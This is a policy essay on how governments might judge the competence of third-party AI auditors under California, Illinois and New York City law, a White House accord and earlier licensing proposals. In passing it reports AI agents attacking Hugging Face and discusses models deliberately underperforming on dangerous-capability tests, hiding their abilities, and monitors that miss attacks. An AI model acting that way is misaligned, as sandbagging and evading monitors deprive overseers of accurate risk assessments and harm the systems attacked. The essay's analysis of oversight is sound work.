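Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea behind such schemes in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy regulation from one of these regulators but can choose which, so the regulators have a reason to develop better and cheaper methods. For AI, the appeal is that private regulators may adapt faster than government agencies. A group of academics and civil-society experts who supported the 2025 bill argued that the technology changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate easily.

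SB 813 as enacted creates the private bodies without the compulsory demand. Developers may choose an IVO, another auditor or nobody.

The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient certifier. In 2025, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers lower their standards to attract clients. A strict certifier would then lose business and might have to relax its standards to survive.

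Supporters of regulatory markets can reply that the government controls the licences, so a private regulator that lets dangerous products through can lose the right to operate. This should make leniency a bad long-term strategy if the government can tell a lenient regulator from a strict one. In food hygiene, the government could count cases of food poisoning. Catastrophes caused by AI are rare, so a lenient regulator could have a clean record for years. The government would therefore need to inspect the regulator's work or test its skill directly. The staff doubted that the Attorney General could "continuously monitor the monitors", and the same doubt applies to the Government Operations Agency.

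Fathom pointed to successful precedents, including the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes US accounting standards. This example supports the claim that a private body can write workable rules, but it is not much evidence that private bodies competing for clients will apply them strictly, because the board does not audit companies.

### Licences and compulsory work

California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which brought forward the opening of the register, also moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. Before the agency had decided what an IVO must be able to do, the order asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to give IVOs a much larger role. The options were to place IVOs inside frontier developers' laboratories for periodic audits, to require independent verification of the developers' safety frameworks and risk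 assessments, and to have IVOs check that a "kill switch" for frontier models worked.

The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's emergency services office and four outside advisers, including Hadfield. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would create the compulsory demand for testing that SB 813 lacks, but the state would write the minimum standards.

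The report also proposes that California license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that fail to maintain enough independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. CalMatters' summary does not mention an examination or specify what evidence of skill an applicant would have to provide. A regulator would find it hard to revoke a licence for lost expertise without some way to measure it, and an IVO facing the loss of its business would have strong reason to contest a general impression that its staff were no longer good enough.

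A wrong designation would also have even greater consequences under the report's plan. At present a developer that distrusts an IVO can ignore it. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that it would give licensed evaluators full access to the people and information they needed, and let the state see their unredacted findings. Companies would have to prove compliance, and a court could make that proof a condition of further development. Wiblin thinks there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every major developer in depth. An incompetent IVO could accept a bad proof, leaving the state to believe that a dangerous company was safe, or reject a good proof and delay a safe company's work.

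The recommendations are not yet law and need legislation, which legislators can propose from 7 December 2026. Wiblin says that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect when signed but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. The governor could instead call a special session, where a bill would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has welcomed the report and named independent verification among the parts he supports.

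In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a similar federal proposal, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The draft leaves the centre to set the qualifications for IVOs, much as SB 813 leaves the agency to define "demonstrated".

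### Who chooses the auditor

The November report also asks California to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, because they hope to work with them again. An auditor under that pressure might describe an ambiguous result more gently, or drop a line of inquiry that the developer finds annoying, without falsifying anything.

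Having officials assign IVOs to developers would remove much of the reward for leniency, so it would address the race to the bottom more directly than licensing does. But admitting a bad auditor would do more harm, because a developer that wanted a thorough audit could no longer avoid a weak IVO. Officials would also have to know which IVO could handle which job. If they assigned IVOs in rotation, the weakest would get as much work as the best. Assigning them by skill would require evidence of each team's strengths in areas such as cybersecurity or biology, which a single yes-or-no designation does not provide.

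Auditors may also depend on developers for more than fees. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI provided the credits free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Even if officials assigned the auditor for the next investigation, that auditor might still need free credits from the developer. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would deal with this problem better than assignment alone.

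One of the report's funding proposals might discourage thorough audits. It would add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors and spend the proceeds on CalCompute, a public computing project. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, companies would pay a larger surcharge for a long, thorough audit than for a short one. This would matter less if the state fixed the scope of each audit.

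### Three ways to demonstrate expertise

The agency could define "demonstrated" as shown by past reports, an interview with experts or an observed test. The two firms that joined the register would fare differently under each.

Past reports are the easiest evidence to collect. The compliance firm could submit dozens of neat audits of hiring software, while the four specialists might have only two reports on frontier models, both covered by confidentiality agreements with developers. Expert readers would probably see which firm had done the relevant work and whether its conclusions followed from its tests, but they could not see the faults that either firm had missed. Applicants would also choose their best reports unless the agency asked for every audit over several years and compared them with problems that surfaced later. Even then, a new firm would have nothing to send, and the people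 who wrote an established firm's best reports might have left.

In an interview, a panel could ask the lead auditor how she would find out whether a model that fails at a hacking task lacks the ability or is deliberately underperforming. It could then change the facts and ask again. The compliance firm would probably soon struggle, however good its paperwork. The panel would find it harder to tell a skilled team from one that only talks well, because people can describe methods they have never made work. It would also need expert members, and most experts work for developers or other auditors. Set cases and a common marking scheme would reduce favouritism but not eliminate it.

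In an observed test, the agency would give both teams the same model, the same amount of time and the access a real audit allows, then compare their findings with faults the examiners already knew about. This test would provide the strongest evidence of the three but would also cost the most. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, shows that the bill once let the commission charge applicants for its costs. Legislators removed that power in 2026, and the enacted text does not replace it.

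Requiring "demonstrated" competence will not force the agency to choose the test. California's privacy regulator used similar language in draft rules of November 2026 for audits of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. According to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* (2026), the audit team would need "demonstrated competence" in the relevant data systems. The broker's management would have to sign a certification, under penalty of perjury, that covers the auditor's qualifications. This may deter lying, but a manager who cannot judge an auditor's skill could sign in good faith and be wrong.

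The criteria are due in May 2027, so the agency will find it hard to build a good observed test in time. It could reasonably begin by assessing applicants on past reports and interviews, which should exclude those like the compliance firm, and require every IVO to pass an observed test by a fixed later date or lose its designation. The first published criteria should include that date, because a proposal to test IVOs will meet more resistance once a few of them have clients and take part in the agency's consultations. If the legislature makes their audits compulsory in the meantime, the state will also be reluctant to remove any of the few organisations able to carry them out.

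## Compulsory AI audits in New York City and Illinois, and the White House accord

Unlike California, New York City and Illinois have passed laws that require some companies to hire an AI auditor. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will apply to the largest frontier developers from 2028. In September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors, although no law requires them to. Under all these arrangements, companies choose their own auditors, and no official checks an auditor's skill before the work begins.

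| | Local Law 144 | Illinois Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers using automated hiring tools | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The six companies that signed |
| What the auditor examines | Whether a tool favours some groups of applicants | Whether the developer met the Act's safety and transparency duties | Whether safety controls work as intended |
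| Independence | No role in the tool; no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor | No financial interest in either direction; pay cannot depend on the result | "Independent", with no definition |
| Competence | No requirement | "Demonstrated competence", with no definition | No requirement |

### Bias audits of hiring software

Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of each automated hiring tool every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The central calculation is the "impact ratio", which compares groups' selection rates. If a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 male applicants and 120 of 800 female applicants for interview, the selection rates are 20 per cent and 15 per cent, and the impact ratio for women is 15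 divided by 20, or 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement on the issues in the audit. They exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. The definition does not explicitly require a degree, a certificate, experience or knowledge of statistics, so an impartial person with no technical training would probably meet it.

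This matters less than it would for a frontier model, because software can do the arithmetic. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool their company built to do this after studying audits conducted under the law. But they list data reliability among the problems they met, and judging whether to trust an employer's data takes more skill than the arithmetic does.

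*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave it to the auditor, or to a standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also allows an audit to leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, provided the published results disclose this. If an employer changed the tool's settings in June and supplied data only up to May, a careful auditor would ask what had happened since, but a less careful one might disclose the dates, calculate every ratio correctly and publish a reassuring result about settings the employer no longer used.

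### What the evidence from New York measures

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published the main official review of the law, an audit of its enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

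RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. Several instances may have come from the same company, and nobody had established that any of them was a violation. Even so, the gap suggests that the department was missing most of what a second reviewer could see. DCI Consulting notes that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

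The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An outsider cannot tell from such an employer's website whether it is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and an employer can persuade itself that its recruiters always make the final decision.

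This is a problem of scope as well as enforcement, and better auditors would not solve it, because the employer never hires one. The law's scope also limits what an audit can find, because the required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. A competent audit could therefore report good ratios for a tool that rejected nearly everyone over 50.

None of this establishes whether New York's bias auditors are competent. The Comptroller examined a city department, and the 17 instances concern employers' conduct. To measure the auditors' competence, a second team of known skill would have to reanalyze the original data from a sample of published audits and count the serious problems the first auditors missed. If they missed hardly any, the law's lack of a qualification requirement would look harmless for this kind of work.

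Stronger enforcement could make the question more urgent. When the city starts to pursue employers that have not posted an audit, more of them will buy one, and those that only want to avoid a penalty will have little reason to pay extra for an auditor who asks awkward questions about the data.

### Illinois and "demonstrated competence"

The Illinois legislature passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

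The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer of such models is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

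The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience "employing or contracting with individuals" who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. California's SB 813 similarly requires verification organisations to have "demonstrated expertise", but it makes an agency decide what counts. The Illinois Act does not specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate competence, and it creates no examination, state approval or register of auditors. In practice, the developer judges whether the firm it wants to hire is competent.

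The clause about experience requires the firm to have worked with experts at some point, but does not require those experts to take part in the audit. The compliance firm from the Californian example, whose staff had never tested a frontier model, could hire a specialist for a short project in 2027 and truthfully claim the experience in 2028. The Attorney General could argue that such experience is only one part of competence, since the Act uses the word "including". That seems the better reading, but a developer choosing an auditor has no official list or criteria to consult.

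The Act also requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, generally accepted auditing standards are the rules that accountants follow when they audit financial statements. If the legislature meant these rules, they would help auditors with evidence and documentation but hardly with finding out what a model can do. If it meant equivalent standards for frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues have conceded that nobody has agreed on sufficiently detailed ones.

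California may supply the missing definition. Its agency must publish criteria for verification organisations by May 2027, eight months before the Illinois duty begins. If Illinois officials questioned a developer's choice of organisation, the developer could easily defend it by citing a Californian designation. The usefulness of that defence would depend on whether Californian officials had watched the organisation test a model or had only read its staff's CVs.

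Illinois keeps a register of developers. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts, and the state emergency management agency publishes a list of the companies that have filed. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statute does not require the statement to cover the competence of the developer's safety staff, although the agency may require further information.

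### How much skill an Illinois audit needs

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and to follow that framework. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon.

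Some of the audit work is easy, such as checking that the framework is on the developer's website and that the developer has reviewed it within the year. The Act requires the framework to cover ten subjects but sets no minimum level of safety for most of them, so a developer could set a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, keep to it and still receive a clean report from an excellent auditor.

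But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its new model gives no meaningful help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon, the auditor apparently has to consider whether this is false. A skilled team would study the tests behind the statement, ask whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw the capability out, and perhaps repeat some of the work. A weaker team might only confirm that a test had taken place and that the responsible manager believed the result. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the weaker team could justify stopping there.

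The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but does not expressly mention access to the model itself. A capable auditor would presumably argue that she needed it to assess the developer's claims, while one who did not know how to test a model would have no reason to ask. The same contract could therefore produce a signed audit report based on either an investigation of the model or a review of paperwork.

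### What Illinois can find out afterwards

Illinois makes finished audits much more visible than California's AB 1405 does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and a summary, and send the redacted version to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The report must name the people involved in the audit, describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. An expert reader could look up the names to see whether anyone on the team had published work on frontier models.

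The developer, however, decides what to redact. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe the kind of material removed and explain why. Some redaction is unavoidable, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards should not go on a website. But the state, too, is entitled only to a redacted report. The Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during an investigation.

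Repeating an audit could be harder still. To protect its secrets, a developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict them from taking notes, copying documents or keeping materials. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, but the Act does not require the auditor to keep working papers. A second team asked to find out why the first missed a fault might therefore have the first team's conclusions but very little of the evidence behind them.

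The Act penalizes developers but has no penalty for an incompetent auditor. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to obtain the required audit. The Attorney General could argue that an audit by an unqualified firm does not meet the Act's requirement, but this might be the first time any official considered the firm's skill, and the developer might already have relied on the report for a year.

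A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect the second of their four audit levels to cost. The penalty may be enough to stop a developer from skipping the audit, since skipping it would save little money and attract bad publicity. But it gives the developer much less reason to pay for a deeper audit than the law clearly requires.

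### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page voluntary accord commits each company to internal safety controls, an internal team to check them and oversight by a committee of its board. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company is also to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls are operating as intended.

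That phrase is the clause's only requirement for who the auditor must be. It requires independence without defining it and does not require competence. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord names no auditors, sets no detailed standards for what they must test and creates no government certification. The companies agree to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will have a large part in deciding what counts as a good audit of their own businesses. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the quoted text contains no promise to publish anything.

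The auditors' task is more technical than much of the Illinois audit. To test a monitoring system, an auditor would ideally make a model misbehave and check whether the system detects it. An auditor without the skill to do this could still read the system's specification and interview its engineers, but might then form a favourable view of a monitor that misses most attacks.

The companies have since agreed on a timetable. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from a Russian state news agency, quotes a White House statement issued after a meeting on 3 December. By this account, the companies pledged to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If so, each company would choose its auditor about a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor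 will presumably apply. Until those standards existed, it would be hard to specify what skills the auditor needed.

Anthropic picked an outside evaluator before it signed the accord. On 18 September it announced that Accenture, a large consulting company, would place evaluators inside Anthropic, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, in the lead. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, Anthropic cited Accenture's experience in helping businesses and governments to deploy AI, and acknowledged that embedded evaluation was too new to have standards for scope, access or the reporting of concerns. Experience of deploying AI in a bank is useful, but discovering that a model is hiding what it can do takes a different skill. Faculty's staff may well have that skill too, but outsiders have no test results by which to judge.

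Much of the public argument about such evaluators concerns independence. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on the day of Anthropic's announcement. They asked that evaluators not belong to frontier developers, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned the independence of METR, which Anthropic also hoped to involve, because of METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

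Independence may get more attention than competence partly because it is easier to turn into a rule. Checking whether an auditor owns shares in a developer doesn't take the expertise needed to judge whether the auditor understands the developer's models. But rules on independence can also be difficult to apply. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their joint effort over five years. If Anthropic wanted Accenture to do its Illinois audit, lawyers would have to decide whether the joint effort gave either company a "financial interest" in the other, a term the Illinois Act does not define.

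### When the demand comes first

There is a reasonable case for requiring audits before anyone has agreed on how to recognise a good auditor. Few people will spend years learning to audit frontier models if nobody is obliged to buy audits, and it is hard to design an examination for auditors before the work exists. A Californian legislative committee observed that New York's law brought auditing firms into the market. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that Illinois's 2028 start date gives the AI safety community roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the state will need.

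This argument depends on the new demand being for skill. The law only requires a developer to buy an audit report, and a strict auditor's report may be late, expensive and embarrassing. Some developers will want a thorough audit anyway, because they are worried about their models or about being sued. Others will look for a firm presentable enough to satisfy the Attorney General, which favours well-known firms and those with long lists of credentials over small teams of specialists.

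By 2030 a firm that has signed two years of Illinois reports can cite them as demonstrated competence, even if it missed faults. Auditors that companies choose under the accord may start building such a record earlier. A firm hired in December 2026 under a clause with no competence requirement would be an obvious candidate for the compulsory Illinois audit in 2028, since it would already know the developer's systems and have more than a year of relevant experience.

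Illinois can still interrupt this. The legislature could require auditors to describe the relevant work of each person they name in a report, and to store their evidence securely where the state can inspect it. It could also pay a second team to repeat part of a few audits each year. The emergency management agency must report by 1 January 2029 and may recommend changes to the Act. By then, developers will have been choosing auditors for a year, and each of those auditors will have a client willing to vouch for it.

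## Proposals to license frontier AI developers

No law in the United States requires a company to show that it is competent before it trains or releases a frontier model. From 2027, Illinois will bar unregistered developers, but a company can register by filing a form and paying a fee. In 2023 a much stricter licensing system looked possible, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for one.

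### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. As quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, he wanted Congress to set up an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", enforce safety standards and withdraw licences where necessary. According to The Washington Times (2023), he said lawmakers could base the threshold on computing power, but he preferred to base it on what a model can do. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which capabilities worried him, he was reluctant to say.

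In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked for internal and external testing before release and for developers to publish the results. He also suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold. The word "or" leaves open whether the government would check anything before a company started work.

A capability threshold also makes the duty to apply for a licence depend on how well a developer tests its model, because a company that tests badly could honestly conclude that it needs no licence. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a licence to develop models would need a stand-in for capability, such as the amount of computing planned for training.

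In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and other developers, suggested that a company might need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. To get a deployment licence, the company would have to show that it met a set of safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. To get a development licence, it might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run.

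Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing to cover development because thieves could steal a model before its release, and because companies use models internally before the public sees them. They cited as precedents experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights, and American laboratories, which must register and accept inspections if they handle the most dangerous pathogens. They did not call for licensing immediately, and thought it justified only for the highest-risk activities, and only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate.

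Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a third proposal on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Under the proposal, as summarized by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general.

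| | Altman | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Blumenthal and Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would need a licence | Companies that develop or release models above the threshold | Companies that deploy frontier models widely, and perhaps those that develop them | Companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses |
| Threshold | Capability, with no figure | Severe risk to public safety, with no figure | Examples only |
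| Checks on the organisation | Compliance with safety standards | Security, incident records and risk assessments | Risk management, data governance, incident reporting and possible audits |
| Checks on the model | Internal and external tests before release | Compliance with safety standards before wide deployment | Tests before deployment |
| Checks on the skill of staff | None specified | None specified | None specified |

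A sensible argument for not testing a developer's staff is that if a model is safe, it may not matter who built it. Regulators crash-test cars, for example, but do not test the engineers who design them.

But a crash test follows a fixed procedure, so any competent laboratory should get roughly the same result. The result of a search for dangerous capabilities depends much more on who is searching, and under all three proposals the developer could have done much of the searching itself. A regulator that received a clean result would need reason to believe that the developer's testers could have found a problem. Altman also wanted external testing, but the regulator would then need to know whether the outside testers were competent.

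### The missing standard

A licensing agency has to decide what standards applicants must meet. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a research summary from Stanford University's HAI institute, argues that licensing would require a dedicated agency and clear criteria or standards for testing models before release. It estimates that these would take months, if not years, to establish. Anderljung and colleagues had similarly acknowledged in 2023 that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods.

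This objection is strong if the licence is meant to certify that a model is safe in general. Regulators can reproduce real road collisions when they test cars, but a general-purpose model has no single use to reproduce. One customer will use it to draft letters and another to control software. Its abilities can also improve after it is licensed, when someone gives it new tools or trains it further. Carpenter (2024) analyses whether the approval system for medicines would suit frontier AI. Its reasons for a poor fit include that the regulated product is hard to define and that nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms.

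*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that it is unclear how a government programme could certify a model as "safe" when even developers with full access to their models cannot eliminate the models' false statements. The article accepts that certification could reduce some risks, but warns that it could create a false sense of security.

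A regulator could avoid some of these problems by certifying less. It might state that a named team spent six weeks looking for specified biological and cyber capabilities, with the safety filters off, and did not find them. The certificate would not cover the model's accuracy in drafting letters, and readers would have less excuse for treating it as a general guarantee. The regulator would still need a standard for the search, but it would not have to anticipate every use of the model.

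A regulator can set many conditions on the organisation even earlier. It can ask who has access to the model's weights, or whether staff can stop a training run, before anyone agrees on how to measure the risk from biological weapons. So the lack of a complete standard is a reason to start with a narrow licence rather than none. The danger is that the regulator will keep checking what it already can, such as whether a risk policy exists, and postpone the harder tests indefinitely.

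Frequent updates are another problem, since the version that customers use in June may differ greatly from the one licensed in March. The US Food and Drug Administration has explored a partial solution for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can describe certain future changes in its original application, and the approval then covers them. This works best when the device has one purpose and the manufacturer can predict how it will change. For a frontier model, licensing the developer's process for testing updates might be easier, which would make the skill of the people running that process more important.

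### Enforcement, expertise and market power

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the best-known case against the 2023 proposals. They argued that a malicious developer would not apply for a licence. To catch it, a government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, and the monitoring would have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper.

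Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the most capable openly available language models, took 384 specialised chips 60 days to train, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices they found, which ranged from $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost between about $800,000 and nearly $2.3 million. They put the cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. Far too many organisations can afford that for a regulator to monitor them all.

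These figures are a good argument against licensing every capable model for ever, but a weaker one against licensing the few companies at the frontier, whose largest training runs have since become far more expensive and need data centres that are hard to hide. Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that a high computing threshold might be more feasible, but thought it would gain a few years at most. That time could be valuable if developers and governments used it to prepare for the same capabilities becoming cheap. A licence could also reduce carelessness at companies that intend to obey the law, even if it did nothing about those that do not.

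The objection that government lacks expertise is harder to answer. An agency that cannot follow a developer's technical argument will tend to accept it or ask for more paperwork. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a knowledge gap between regulator and industry could lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They suggested making officials wait before joining those companies, rotating them between roles, and drawing on independent experts.

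The FDA's record shows that a public agency can acquire some of the expertise that licensing would require. It approved its first device with AI or machine learning in 1995, and had approved 950 by August 2024. But it built that expertise over decades, mostly on devices with narrow medical purposes, which it could judge against clinical outcomes. A new agency for frontier models would have no comparable record and would compete for staff with developers that pay very well. If it hired outside auditors to supply the missing expertise, the value of the licence would depend on the auditors' competence.

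Licensing may also protect the companies that ask for it. Stanford HAI and AEI both point out that large developers can afford compliance more easily than new ones. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that a few licensed companies would supply the models behind thousands of products, so that one security flaw would affect all of those products. If several employers screened job applicants with the same model, all of them could reject the same person. Kapoor and Narayanan also thought licensed companies would gain power in policy debates, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

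If an agency granted the first licences to the leading developers because they were already leading, the public might take a licence as proof of competence that nobody had tested. A newcomer would then have to overcome its competitors' prestige as well as the cost of applying.

Governments can limit the damage to competition. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for smaller applicants, and the newer state laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Exempting companies by revenue protects start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. If the fee were low, an observed test of skill might be fairer to newcomers than a review of credentials, because a small team could pass without a famous name or a long history.

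### From compulsory licences to voluntary sharing

Licensing had public support in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues cite one poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and another that found 70 per cent support. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also asked senators for a licensing regime.

Congress did not create a licensing system for frontier AI developers. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of only the largest and most advanced models. According to the Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, developers would have had to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. An agency or a federal coordinating body would have overseen the safeguards, and officials would have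 reassessed them as threats changed. That August, *Certified Safe* (2024) tried to provide a detailed scheme for approving frontier models, arguing that earlier work had discussed the idea without working out the details.

A licensing law would also face challenges in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, may cover some algorithms and outputs but would not prevent regulation. Procedural due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away, needs more care. The government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. If an agency withdrew permission after a company had spent a billion dollars on training, the company would want to know which standard it had failed, and a vague requirement to be "competent" would be hard to defend.

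By 2026 federal policy had moved away from compulsory licences. An executive order that June created a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order forbids interpreting it as authority for mandatory licensing or pre-release approval. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to impede American leadership in AI.

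Licensing has returned mainly as a way to regulate the organisations that check developers. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 and California's report of November 2026 would both license these verification organisations. Governments would then have to make fewer technical judgements about each model, but their judgement of the verifiers would matter much more.

### Disclosure in California

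California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also tell the state's emergency services office about certain serious incidents, and it may not punish employees who report catastrophic dangers.

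*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in verifying it. According to the study, this evidence will probably inform later laws.

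These disclosures are more useful for judging competence than a list of certificates. If a developer explains how it tested a model for help with cyberattacks, an expert can see whether it tried a single simple method or gave skilled people several weeks to work on the test. A series of reports may show whether its methods improve. But the developer writes the reports and can redact them, and a well-written account may describe a badly conducted test. The state also lets the company continue without requiring anyone to watch its staff at work. The study says that California needs to strengthen the evaluation of frontier models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

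### Registration in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes disclosure duties similar to California's and creates a register. Large frontier developers must file a statement identifying the company and its owners with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

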